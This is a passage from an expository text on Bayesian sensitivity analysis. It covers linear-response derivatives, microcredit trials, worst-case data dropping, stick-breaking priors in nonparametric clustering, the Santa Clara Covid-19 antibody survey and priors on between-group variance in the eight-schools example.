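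Linear response avoids this by differentiating the optimum itself. Let η be the settings of the fitted distribution. At the optimum, the gradient of the divergence with respect to η is zero. When the prior changes slightly, η has to shift so that the gradient remains zero, and solving for that shift gives

dE[g]/da = g_η H⁻¹ f

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to η, f describes how the change in the prior alters the gradient, and g_η describes how the fitted average of g depends on η. In the two-parameter example, the formula recovers the correct variance of 1 and covariance of 0.9 from a fit in which both were wrong.

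The formula is exact for the fitted averages. It is right for the true posterior only if the fitted averages change with the prior in the same way as the true ones. Giordano and colleagues know of no practical way to check this except by also running a slower method, such as MCMC. They also warn that standard fitting algorithms may stop before reaching a true optimum, which makes the derivatives unreliable.

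### Seven trials of microcredit

Microcredit means small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Researchers ran randomised trials of access to microcredit in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. The economist Rachael Meager combined the seven trials in hierarchical models. Giordano, Broderick, Meager and colleagues (2016) tested the priors of the simpler model in *Fast robustness quantification with variational Bayes*.

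In this model, each site has its own average profit μₖ and average improvement τₖ from access to microcredit. The seven pairs come from a shared normal distribution with means μ and τ. The quantity of interest is τ, the overall effect. Both μ and τ have normal priors centred on 0, with precisions of 0.03 and 0.02 (standard deviations of about 5.8 and 7.1).

The posterior mean of τ was 3.08 with a standard deviation of 1.83, so it was 1.68 standard deviations above zero, short of the conventional 1.96. Generating 2,500 MCMC draws took 45 minutes. The variational fit gave nearly identical posterior averages and took 58 seconds, including the time to compute all the sensitivities.

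The estimate was not particularly sensitive to the prior means, but it was quite sensitive to the prior precisions. The derivative with respect to the prior precision of μ was 8.88 posterior standard deviations of τ per unit of precision. The derivative for the off-diagonal term, which links the priors on μ and τ, was larger still. *Robust Inference with Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2015) had reported the same pattern. Its results barely responded to the prior on the correlation between site profits and site effects, but were "extremely non-robust" to the precisions.

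The figure of 8.88 is for the prior on average profit, μ, although the quantity of interest is the effect of microcredit, τ. For this prior's precision, s is −μ²/2 plus a constant, so by the covariance identity a positive derivative means that τ and μ² have negative posterior covariance. A tighter prior makes values of μ far from zero less plausible, and those values are associated with smaller effects in the posterior.

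Giordano and colleagues calculate that adding 0.04 to the precision of μ would raise the estimate by 0.04 × 8.88 = 0.36 standard deviations, to 2.04 standard deviations, enough to make it look significantly greater than zero. But they checked the linear prediction against a new MCMC run only for an increase of 0.01, from 0.03 to 0.04. The two agreed very closely, as expected for such a small step.

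Extending the line four times as far is risky when the margin over 1.96 is so small. If the posterior were normal, the true shift would be smaller than the linear one by a factor of 1 + 0.04v, where v is the posterior variance of μ. With a posterior standard deviation of 3 for μ, the estimate would reach only 1.94. The standard deviation of τ would also shrink a little, which would have the opposite effect. One more 45-minute run at a precision of 0.07 would have settled whether the estimate passes 1.96.

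Confirming the crossing would not show whether a prior precision of 0.07 is reasonable. It corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 3.8 instead of 5.8, which doesn't seem extreme, since few people would insist on an exact value. The authors present the analysis as a demonstration of the method and don't take a position on the value of microcredit. Given these numbers, a policymaker shouldn't attach much importance to which side of 1.96 the estimate falls on.

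### From prior settings to single households

Derivatives can also measure sensitivity to the likelihood. If each observation n has a weight wₙ, the log posterior is the log prior plus the sum of wₙ log p(yₙ | θ). Changing wₙ from its usual value of 1 to 0 removes the observation. By the same argument as before, the derivative of E[g] with respect to wₙ is the posterior covariance between g and log p(yₙ | θ), so removing the observation should change E[g] by roughly the negative of that covariance.

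Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, used such derivatives to look for small groups of observations on which a conclusion depends. Refitting without each possible group is impractical, since 400 observations contain about a billion groups of four, which would take 33 years at one second per refit. Their method instead computes one derivative per observation, sorts them, and adds up the most influential ones until the predicted change is large enough to change the conclusion. The analyst then refits once without those observations. If the conclusion changes in the refit, it is fragile, however good or bad the approximation was.

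They first applied it to each microcredit trial separately, using ordinary least squares to compare average profits with and without access to microcredit. Profits are in US dollars per two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power.

| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | Households removed to change the sign | Households removed for a significant result of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
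| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 66 |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 32 |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 15 |
| Mongolia | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 | 38 |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 30 |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 58 |

In Mexico, the derivative predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40, and the refit gave 0.40. Without 15 households, the estimate was 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55.

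The influence of the single household is not very alarming, because the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero and its sign was already unreliable. The 15 households matter more, because without them the data would have given strong evidence that microcredit raises profits.

Broderick and colleagues found similar sensitivity in Meager's more elaborate hierarchical model, which pools all seven trials and allows for the extreme profits and losses in the data. Removing 31 of about 35,000 observations reversed the sign of the average effect on the negative tail of profits, and removing 74 reversed it for the positive tail. They also removed sets of 99 and 163 observations chosen to make the reversals significant, but when they refitted the model, the results fell just short of significance.

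The linear prediction failed badly for the variation in effects between countries, which indicates whether a result in one country is a guide to another. For one of the two tails, the method picked 177 observations whose removal was predicted to cut the standard deviation between countries from about 0.10 to 0.02. Refitting the model without them raised it to about 0.86. A standard deviation can't fall below zero, and near zero its estimate is strongly non-linear in the weights. Using the logarithm of the standard deviation did not help.

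### What dropping data measures

Standard errors shrink as the sample grows, but sensitivity to dropping a fixed share of the data generally doesn't. Broderick and colleagues write the largest predicted change as σ × T, where σ is the standard error times √N and T depends on the share dropped and the shape of the influence scores. For a share of 1% and normally distributed scores, T is 0.0266. The predicted change is then 3.4 standard errors for a sample the size of the Mexican trial's, and would be 27 for a million observations.

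Precise results can therefore be fragile even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing 11 of roughly 22,000 people made one health benefit statistically insignificant. Other results are robust. For a cash-transfer programme in Mexico, the effect on poor households in the last period studied lost significance only after 435 observations, or 4% of the sample, were removed.

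Removing the most influential 1% is a harsh test, since ordinary sampling variation wouldn't pick out exactly those people. Broderick and colleagues would treat results that fail it as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, but they don't recommend discarding them, which seems right. Estimates of rare failures will nearly always do badly on this test. If a system fails 10 times in 10,000 runs, dropping 0.1% of the data can remove every failure, which correctly shows how few events the estimate depends on.

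Passing the test is weaker evidence. In the device example, the 10,000 clean runs were really 100 cases repeated. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% stays above 0.99999 after dropping any 100 runs, even though the analysis still wrongly treats the repeated runs as independent.

The approximation can also miss fragile results because it adds up the effects of single observations. For example, a line through the origin fitted to 100 points at x = 1, y = −0.1 and two points at x = 100, y = 100 has a slope of 0.995. The line passes close to the two distant points, so their derivatives are tiny, and the approximation predicts a slope of 0.989 without them. The actual slope without them is −0.1. This is called masking, because each distant point hides the other's influence.

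In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) showed that many published approximations fail in this way on realistic data, even in least-squares regression with a single explanatory variable. The only method that passed all their tests was a simple greedy one, which removes the most influential observation, refits the model, and repeats. In the example above, this method finds both distant points.

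Greedy removal isn't generally guaranteed to find the most influential group either. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) points out that if the most influential single observation isn't in that group, the first step is a mistake that later steps can't undo. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) formally defines masking and this kind of greedy failure. Finding a damaging group therefore proves that a result is fragile, but the result may still be fragile if the search finds none.

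### Priors far from the base prior

A linear prediction can have a very large error when the new prior is very different from the old one. A standard way to connect the two is a mixture, (1 − ε) × old prior + ε × new prior, with ε running from 0 to 1. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2016), in *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes*, studied the effect of extrapolating from the slope at ε = 0 to ε = 1.

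The slope at zero equals the true change multiplied by the ratio of p(y) under the new prior to p(y) under the old one, where p(y) is the denominator in Bayes' rule. If the new prior fits the data much better, the slope is far too steep. In the normal example, replacing the prior centred on 0 with an equally wide one centred on 5 raises the posterior mean from 4.31 to 5. The ratio is 5.6, so the line gives 8.2, well above the data and the centres of both priors.

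If both priors had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.5, the ratio would be 518. Mixing in 10% of the new prior would then produce 98% of the full change, and the curve would be almost flat after that. Giordano and colleagues saw this steep start and quick levelling in a simulation. They proposed using an approximate average of the slope over the whole path, which predicted the change well in that simulation. Estimates of such slopes from MCMC draws can have infinite variance if the new prior has heavier tails than the old one.

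In the device example, the slope was nearly flat even though the change was large. A small derivative therefore does not guarantee that distant priors have little effect, and a large one may greatly overstate their effect.

### When is a derivative large?

The size of a derivative depends on the units of the setting. In the microcredit model, the derivative is 8.88 standard deviations per unit of precision, but a whole unit is a large change. Adding it to a precision of 0.03 would shrink the prior standard deviation from 5.8 to 1. If the analyst describes the prior by its standard deviation instead, the same sensitivity becomes −0.09 per unit. Multiplying the derivative by a plausible change in the setting removes the ambiguity, but someone must then judge which changes are plausible.

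Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local sensitivity diagnostics for Bayesian inference*, showed that several measures of prior sensitivity grow without limit as data accumulate. Each measure is the largest ratio of posterior change to prior change over all small changes to the prior. With n observations and k parameters, these measures grow at the rate n^(k/2) if the class of priors contains every prior sufficiently close to the base prior. At that rate, quadrupling the sample doubles the measure in a model with one parameter and multiplies it by 1,024 in a model with ten.

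This is consistent with the usual result that data eventually overwhelm the prior, because that result concerns a fixed alternative prior, whereas here the worst alternative changes with the data. As the sample grows, the posterior shrinks into a region whose volume falls like n^(−k/2). A change to the prior inside that region moves very little prior probability, so it counts as small, but it affects nearly all of the posterior.

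Worst-case sensitivity therefore depends on how one measures the distance between priors. If distance is the amount of probability moved, sensitivity grows without bound as the sample size increases. If distance is the largest percentage difference between the two densities at any point, sensitivity stays bounded, because priors that differ by at most 1% everywhere give posteriors that differ by at most about 2% everywhere, at any sample size. If only the centre of a normal prior may move, the derivative is λ/(λ + q), which falls towards zero as the data's precision q grows.

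Gustafson and Wasserman found that suitable restrictions on the class of priors give better behaviour. Smith and Rigat used bounds on the distance between posteriors to test a model of blood glucose in people with diabetes against alternative priors. The brittleness theorems are an extreme form of the unrestricted case. For a safety claim, a worst-case derivative is informative only if it is limited to changes that a reasonable person might have made before seeing the data, which excludes a spike placed exactly where the data later fell.

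## Counting clusters: sensitivity in nonparametric models

Nonparametric Bayesian models, in which the number of parameters has no fixed limit and can grow with the data, often have priors so indirect that hardly anyone can say whether they are reasonable. For example, a biologist who sorts flowers into species by their measurements may not know how many species there are. A nonparametric clustering model allows for infinitely many clusters, only some of which appear in any data set, so it needs a prior on the sizes of all of them. *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (with Discussion)* (Giordano, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed a fast way to check how much that prior matters.

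### Breaking a stick

The standard prior for these models is the Dirichlet process. To build it, start with a stick of length 1, which stands for all the probability. Break off a random fraction ν₁ and give that piece to the first cluster. Then break a fraction ν₂ off what remains for the second cluster, and so on without end. The share of cluster k is

πₖ = νₖ × (1 − ν₁)(1 − ν₂)…(1 − νₖ₋₁)

In a Dirichlet process, each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution with mean 1/(1 + α), where α is the concentration parameter. With α = 0.1, the first cluster gets 91% of the probability on average. With α = 4, it gets 20%, and many smaller clusters share the rest.

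The same prior has an equivalent description in which observations arrive one at a time. Observation n starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + n − 1), and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of clusters among N observations:

E[K] = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1)

| α | Expected clusters, 150 observations | Expected clusters, 10,000 observations |
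|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 31.8 |

Once N is large, doubling the sample adds only about 0.7α clusters, whereas doubling α nearly doubles the count.

Multiplying the probabilities instead of adding them gives the prior probability of one particular grouping. It depends on α through αᴷ, where K is the number of clusters, and through a factor that is the same for every grouping. Doubling α therefore doubles the odds of any grouping with four clusters against any grouping with three, at every sample size. MacEachern and Lee point out in *Invited Discussion* that, for this reason, more data does not remove the effect of α on clustering. A factor of two doesn't matter if the data favour three clusters by a million to one. But if the fourth cluster would be a single unusual flower, the odds may be close to even, and then α can determine the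 number of clusters.

### Changing the whole density

The Beta distribution is popular here because it makes the computation easy, and Giordano and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone justifying it as a statement of belief. An analyst should therefore try other distributions as well as other values of α. Power-scaling can't test other distributions, because it turns a Beta(1, α) density into another Beta density that differs only in α.

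Their method adds a function φ to the log density of the fractions:

log P(ν | t) = log P₀(ν) + tφ(ν) + constant

Here P₀ is the base density, φ gives the direction of the change and t its size. Setting φ = log(P₁/P₀) and moving t from 0 to 1 turns P₀ into any chosen alternative P₁, as long as P₁ has no probability where P₀ has none. For a quantity of interest g, the derivative at t = 0 is

dg/dt = ∫ Ψ(ν) φ(ν) dν

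The function Ψ is the influence function. Extra prior density raises g where Ψ is positive and lowers it where Ψ is negative. The analyst computes Ψ once, by linear response, and can then estimate the effect of any φ.

The device with 100 failure-free trials and a uniform prior is a simple example, with the failure rate in place of ν. The function g is 1 for rates below 1% and 0 for rates above, and its posterior average is 0.64. By the covariance identity, Ψ is the posterior density times (g − 0.64), so it is positive below 1% and negative above. If |φ| is at most δ, the most damaging choice of φ is −δ where Ψ is positive and +δ where it is negative. With δ = 1, this divides the prior density by 2.7 below 1% and multiplies it by 2.7 above 1%, before rescaling.

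The probability that the failure rate is below 1% then falls from 0.64 to 0.19, and the linear approximation predicts 0.18. In the opposite direction, the true value is 0.93, but the approximation gives 1.10, which is impossible for a probability. The effect also depends heavily on the base prior. The same worst-case change to the Beta(1,999) prior lowers the probability only from 0.99998 to 0.9999, so the claim would pass the test under that prior.

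### Why the change needs a bound

A derivative can be accurate in every direction and still mislead someone searching for the worst one. For a fixed φ, the error shrinks faster than t as t goes to zero, but some directions may need a far smaller t than others, and someone searching for the worst direction may land on those. The search therefore requires Fréchet differentiability, which means that the linear approximation is accurate for all sufficiently small changes at once. Giordano and colleagues prove this for their variational fits when the size of a change is measured by the largest absolute value of φ.

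The proof would fail if "small" referred to the area between the two densities. Variational Bayes minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that becomes enormous when the fitted distribution has probability where the prior has almost none. Suppose the prior and the fitted distribution are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying the prior density by e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ on a stretch of width 0.001 removes only 0.1% of the prior probability but raises the divergence by 10, and a smaller factor would raise it further. A limit on the absolute value of φ rules out such changes because it limits the factor by which the density can change at any point.

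The bound also rules out some ordinary alternative priors. Changing α adds a multiple of log(1 − ν), which is unbounded as ν approaches 1, to the log density, so the paper treats α separately. The theorem also does not specify how small δ must be for the approximation to be good enough for a particular purpose. The only way to find out is to refit the model under some of the alternative priors and compare the results, as the paper does for three data sets.

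### Irises: species seen and species not yet seen

The first data set contains four measurements on each of 150 irises from three species. With α = 2, the model found about three clusters. Giordano and colleagues then varied α from 0.1 to 4, which raised the prior expected number of clusters from 1.5 to 15. The posterior expected number of clusters in the data stayed close to three. The worst-case change to the stick-breaking density with δ = 1 also had only a small effect, even though the resulting prior was unrealistic.

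The expected number of clusters in a new sample of 150 flowers varied much more, from about 3.0 to 5.6. The linear approximation reproduced both patterns and was least accurate far from α = 2.

The one-at-a-time rule explains the difference. After 150 flowers, the next flower starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + 150). Another 150 flowers add about 0.7α clusters. If the first 150 formed three clusters and all three reappear, the total is 3.1 for α = 0.1 and 5.7 for α = 4. The measurements can separate the flowers already collected but contain very little information about species that nobody has collected yet. An engineer who sorts failure reports into types has the same difficulty predicting how many new types will turn up.

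The range from 3.0 to 5.6 probably overstates the problem, because finding only three clusters among 150 flowers is evidence about α. Under the Dirichlet process, three clusters are most probable when α is about 0.39, about 50 times less probable when α = 2, and 26,000 times less probable when α = 4. When α is between 0.1 and 1, three clusters are at most about 3.3 times less probable than at the best value, and the model predicts between 3.1 and 3.7 clusters in the new sample. In one of the published comments, Rebaudo, Fasano and colleagues suggest giving α its own prior so that the data can inform it. This should remove most of the sensitivity for the irises, although the analyst would also have to check the new prior.

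*Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Liu, Giordano and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and shorter study, used the same flowers with α between 0.5 and 15. Changing the stick-breaking density changed the total number of clusters but barely changed the number with at least three flowers. The linear approximation worked over the whole range when it started from α = 13, but not when it started from α = 3. It extrapolated better from many clusters to few than from few to many, probably because it is hard to predict when an almost empty cluster will fill up.

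### Mouse genes and Kenyan thrushes

The second application in the 2023 paper groups mouse genes by how their activity changes after an influenza infection. Each gene has 42 measurements, three at each of 14 time points. Biologists use such groups to guess which genes have similar functions, so the quantity of interest is the probability that each pair of genes belongs to the same group.

Giordano and colleagues changed α from 6 to 0.1 and to 12, which correspond to about 2 and 50 clusters in the prior. No pair's probability changed by more than about 0.03, because changing α alters the prior mainly where the influence function Ψ is small. They then designed a change to the density that lined up with the large values of Ψ, and its effects were about ten times as large. They still thought it unlikely that any scientific conclusion would change. That seems right for the overall pattern of groups,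 but a shift of that size could matter to someone interested in a particular pair.

The third application concerns the Taita thrush, an endangered bird that lives in fragments of a once-continuous cloud forest in Kenya. The data cover 155 birds and seven genetic markers. The model gives each bird its own stick, whose pieces are the shares of its ancestry from different populations. Most birds in the Mbololo forest came mainly from one population and most in Ngangao from another, but a few birds in each place had a large share of the other's ancestry, which suggests migration.

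The worst-case change with δ = 1 nearly halved the Ngangao-type ancestry of the unusual Mbololo birds, while the Mbololo-type ancestry of the unusual Ngangao birds was less sensitive. Ngangao-type ancestry in Mbololo birds would normally suggest migration from Ngangao to Mbololo, so the test casts doubt on migration in that direction, although the paper's summary gives the opposite direction.

The approximation also made its worst errors on the thrushes. It predicted that a third population, found mainly in the Chawia forest, would shrink more than it did when the authors refitted the model. For one other bird, the refit greatly increased the share of the second population, but the approximation did not predict any of this increase. Its average for the unusual Mbololo birds was still about right, so an accurate average is weak evidence that the predictions for individual birds are correct.

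The table gives the computing times in seconds.

| | Irises | Mouse genes | Thrushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1 | 30 | 7 |
| Refit at a new α | 0.5 | 30 | 5 |
| Derivative with respect to α | 0.02 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Each further prediction from it | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Influence function at 1,000 points | 0.09 | 3 | 0.6 |

The derivative is at least ten times faster than a refit, but no refit here takes longer than half a minute. An analyst who wants to try a handful of values of α on data sets of this size should refit. The influence function is more valuable because there is no short list of alternative densities to try, and it shows which ones are worth refitting with. It identified these even for the thrush data, where the predictions were unreliable.

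### Different counts, nearly the same density

Many people use these models only to estimate the density of the data, meaning how common each value is, and are not interested in the clusters. Density estimates can be stable even when the number of clusters is not. Gil-Leyva and Mena fitted ten models with different stick-breaking priors to a standard data set on galaxies. Five of the priors were Pitman–Yor processes, in which later breaks tend to take smaller fractions and leave more probability for small clusters. The estimated densities were very similar across the ten models, but the expected number of clusters changed even after mild changes to the prior.

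Ascolani, Catalano and Prünster describe a sharper example from 2015. De Blasi and colleagues drew 50 observations from a mixture of two normal distributions and fitted models with five different priors, all deliberately set to expect 25 clusters. The most probable posterior number of clusters ranged from 2 to 9 across priors, while the density estimates were almost indistinguishable. The Dirichlet process was the least effective at correcting the wrong prior expectation.

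This happens because different numbers of clusters can produce nearly the same density. For example, a mixture of two equally common normal clusters centred on −0.3 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.954, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density at the centre differs from that of a single standard normal by only 0.2%. Even 10,000 observations would barely distinguish the two, so the inferred number of clusters depends largely on the prior. The prediction for the next value is almost the same either way.

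Density estimates are not always stable, however. Griffin and Kalli fitted the galaxy data with a model in which the smoothness of the density depends on a setting called *a*. The concentration parameter hardly affected the density, but *a* did. The density had one peak at *a* = 0.12 and two peaks at each of two smaller values. The iris data also reverse the usual pattern, since the number of clusters in the data was stable and a prediction was not.

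### Objections and the authors' reply

Griffin and Kalli also found a case where the derivative fails abruptly. Near a = 0.035, the fitted density jumps because the variational fit has many local optima and a different one becomes the best. The derivative describes changes in only one optimum, so it doesn't account for the switch. Griffin and Kalli tried following 100 local optima at once, which tracked the jump well from one starting value of a but mostly failed from two others.

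Ascolani, Catalano and Prünster question the variational approximation, which truncates the stick-breaking after a fixed number of pieces. The iris analysis uses 15 pieces, although the expected number of clusters among 150 flowers is already 15 under the full prior with α = 4. This should matter little when the data support three clusters. More broadly, they are concerned that two priors can be close as distributions and still imply very different growth in the number of clusters. For example, a Pitman–Yor process can be very close to a Dirichlet process, but its number of clusters eventually grows like a power of the sample size instead of the logarithm. They therefore can't rule out that the approximation clusters large data sets differently from the original model.

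The paper argues that a sensitivity check should cover the whole procedure, including the approximation. This is reasonable for someone who will report the variational result, but such a check doesn't show whether the exact posterior is equally stable. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics (Rejoinder)*, add that analysts can avoid the variational approximation by applying the covariance identity to MCMC draws. They welcome the idea of following several optima and suggest also approximating how good each one is, to detect when their ranking changes.

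In their comment, MacEachern and Lee note that the prior on cluster locations also affects the number of clusters. For a fixed α, a wider prior tends to produce fewer and larger clusters. They also ask about sensitivity to the loss function, which determines how an analyst summarises the posterior. In their reply, Giordano and colleagues derive a formula for this sensitivity and show that it can perform badly. When they use it to predict the effect of reporting the median instead of the mean, the predicted difference can never exceed 1, whatever the units of the data, although the true difference can be any size. They conclude that derivatives are easy to obtain for almost any assumption, but that it is hard to show that a particular derivative predicts the result of a refit.

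## The Santa Clara antibody survey: priors on variation between groups

Hierarchical models include a parameter for how much groups differ. When there are only a few groups, the hyperprior on that parameter can determine the conclusion. This happened with a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers took their results as evidence that infections outnumbered reported cases by at least 50 to one. The precision the data could support depended on how much the accuracy of an antibody test varies from study to study, and only three studies had measured how often the test detects an infection.

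### Fifty positive tests

In early April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) were positive. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity and zip code, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county's residents had antibodies, which was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from areas with outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*.

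A test's sensitivity, δ, is the share of people with antibodies who test positive. Its specificity, γ, is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. If the prevalence (the share of people with antibodies) is π, the expected share of positive tests is

p = πδ + (1 − π)(1 − γ)

and solving for the prevalence gives

π = (p + γ − 1) / (δ + γ − 1)

The table applies this formula to the 50 positive tests.

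| Specificity | Sensitivity | False positives among the 50 | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 80% | 16 | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 80% | 50 | 0% |
| 99.5% | 40% | 16 | 2.5% |
| 99.5% | 6.5% | 14 | 17% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by one percentage point is enough to reduce the estimated prevalence from 1.3% to zero. A review by Johns Hopkins also noted that even a modest change in the assumed specificity alters the survey's conclusions. The survey's first report, of 11 April, cited 401 samples known to be free of antibodies, of which two tested positive. A test with a specificity of 98.5% would give two or fewer false positives in 401 such samples about 6% of the time.

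Gelman and Carpenter first gave π, γ and δ uniform priors and used the calibration data from that report, which also included 103 positive results from 122 samples known to have antibodies. The 95% interval for the prevalence was 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari got 0.1% to 1.9% from the same model and data in *Building up to a hierarchical model* (2022, updated April 2026), a notebook for the *Bayesian Workflow* book. Each is the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior. Several intervals are probably almost equally short, which would explain the different lower ends.

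### Letting accuracy vary between studies

A revised report of 27 April had much more calibration data, with 16 false positives in 3,324 samples across 13 specificity studies and 130 positives in 157 samples across three sensitivity studies. Pooling these data gives a prevalence of 0.7% to 1.9%, which seems to rule out zero.

Pooling assumes that every study had the same error rates, and the data contradict this. Four of the specificity studies, with 341 samples in total, produced 11 of the 16 false positives. The largest study had none in 1,102 samples. At the four studies' combined false-positive rate of 3.2%, the Santa Clara survey would have had about 107 false positives, more than twice the number of positive tests it found.

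Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the accuracy differ between studies. For study j,

logit(γⱼ) ~ normal(μ_γ, σ_γ)

logit(δⱼ) ~ normal(μ_δ, σ_δ)

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) converts a probability to log odds. The two standard deviations, σ_γ and σ_δ, measure the variation between studies, and setting both to zero brings back the pooled model. The Santa Clara survey enters as one more study with no calibration data, so its accuracy is a new draw from these distributions. The prevalence has a uniform prior, and the two means have normal(4, 2) priors.

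The hyperpriors on σ_γ and σ_δ are half-normal, that is, normal curves centred on zero with the negative half removed. Gelman and Carpenter started with a scale of 1 for both as a weak default and then tried 0.3.

| Prior on σ_γ | Prior on σ_δ | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 0 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Half-normal(0, 1) | Half-normal(0, 1) | 1.6% | 0 to 16% |
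| Half-normal(0, 0.3) | Half-normal(0, 0.3) | 1.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Half-normal(0, 1) | Half-normal(0, 0.2) | 1.5% | 0.3% to 2.4% |

The top and bottom rows come from Gelman's earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), which used central intervals and, in the hierarchical model, flat priors on the two means. These differences are small compared with the jump from 2% to 16%.

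### Why three studies are too few

Although only 1.5% of people tested positive, the model allows a prevalence of 16% because the test might miss nearly every infection. Under the weak hyperpriors, the 95% interval for the test's sensitivity in Santa Clara runs from 6.5% to 100%.

The three sensitivity studies found sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%. Even if these figures were exact, three values would give very little information about the spread of the distribution they came from. For three draws from a normal distribution, the usual 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. For 13 draws, the number of specificity studies, it runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times. The specificity data can therefore limit σ_γ reasonably well, but the upper limit on σ_δ has to come mostly from its hyperprior.

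Under a half-normal(0, 1) hyperprior, σ_δ has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2. With an average sensitivity of 82% and σ_δ = 2, a new study could easily have a sensitivity as low as 8%. Under a half-normal(0, 0.3) hyperprior, the chance that σ_δ exceeds even 1 is less than one in a thousand.

The uniform prior on prevalence makes the problem worse. The range of prevalences that fit the 50 positive tests widens in proportion to 1/(δ + γ − 1), so after averaging over prevalence, a sensitivity of 8% gets about ten times as much weight as one of 80%. In the comments under his post, Gelman said other studies made a prevalence above 10% very unlikely, but he didn't expect that adding this information to the prior would help much. An upper limit of 10% would still be useless for estimating how many people had been infected.

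Gelman and Carpenter also varied both hyperprior scales between 0.01 and 1. The median prevalence hardly changed. The upper end of the interval depended on the scale for sensitivity, and the interval excluded extremely high prevalences only when that scale was 0.5 or less. The lower end was fairly stable unless the scale for specificity was close to zero, in which case the interval became artificially narrow.

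Gelman and Carpenter changed the scale from 1 to 0.3 after seeing the 16% result, which resembles adjusting priors until a result looks acceptable. They argue that the absurd result reminded them of something they already knew, that the accuracy of such tests should not vary this much. This is a reasonable defence, but 0.3 is somewhat tight. With sampling noise subtracted, the three sensitivity studies suggest a σ_δ of roughly 0.75, and half-normal(0, 0.3) gives only a 1% chance of a value that high. The upper limit of 2.1% therefore depends on a judgement about antibody tests that the three studies do little to support. A scale of 0.5, which Gelman and Carpenter consider weakly informative here, is easier to defend.

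### The claim about undetected infections

If 2.5% of the population is 50 times the reported cases, the reported cases were about 0.05% of the population. The interval under the tighter hyperpriors, 0.1% to 2.1%, is then 2 to 42 times the reported cases. Under the weak hyperpriors, the multiple could be anything up to about 320.

The fatality rate is just as uncertain. The survey's figures imply that about 0.005% of the population died, so a prevalence of 0.1% to 2.1% gives a fatality rate between 0.24% and 5%. This range includes all of the 0.5% to 1% range that the survey appeared to contradict. The comparison is not exact, because Bendavid and colleagues adjusted for demographics and these intervals are unadjusted. The individual records needed for a proper adjustment were not public.

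Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were consistent with the claim that infections were 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, but did not support it, because they were also consistent with almost no infections. They don't regard this as a weakness of Bayesian methods. Will Fithian, using non-Bayesian methods, also found that the survey could not rule out a prevalence of zero once specificity was allowed to vary. An analyst who pools the studies doesn't have to choose a hyperprior, but is assuming that the variation between studies is exactly zero, which is a much stronger assumption than any hyperprior in the table.

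The final version of the survey, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), concluded that Covid-19 was likely more widespread than the case count indicated. That conclusion requires a prevalence of only about 0.05%, and the whole interval under the tighter hyperpriors is above that. Estimating how much more widespread or how deadly it was would have required far better knowledge of the test's accuracy.

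### Eight schools and the inverse-gamma prior

In Santa Clara, a weak hyperprior allowed too much variation between groups. A hyperprior meant to be vague can also do the opposite and make the groups look nearly identical. Gelman (2006) showed this in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* with a standard example in which eight schools tested coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test. As *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains, each school ran a randomised experiment, and a regression that adjusted for students' earlier scores gave the estimated effect of coaching at that school.

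The estimates range from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects between schools. The likelihood is highest at σ = 0 but declines gradually, to 80% of its peak at 5 points, 40% at 10 points and 5% at 20 points.

For many years the usual vague choice was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on the variance σ², with ε set to a tiny number such as 0.001. It was convenient for computation, and the examples supplied with BUGS, an early program for Bayesian modelling, used it. Its density is

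p(σ²) ∝ (σ²)^(−ε − 1) × exp(−ε/σ²)

When ε is tiny and σ is well above √ε, this is almost the same as a density for σ proportional to 1/σ. Such a prior gives equal probability to the ranges 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. It is flat on a logarithmic scale, but its density for σ rises steeply as σ approaches zero.

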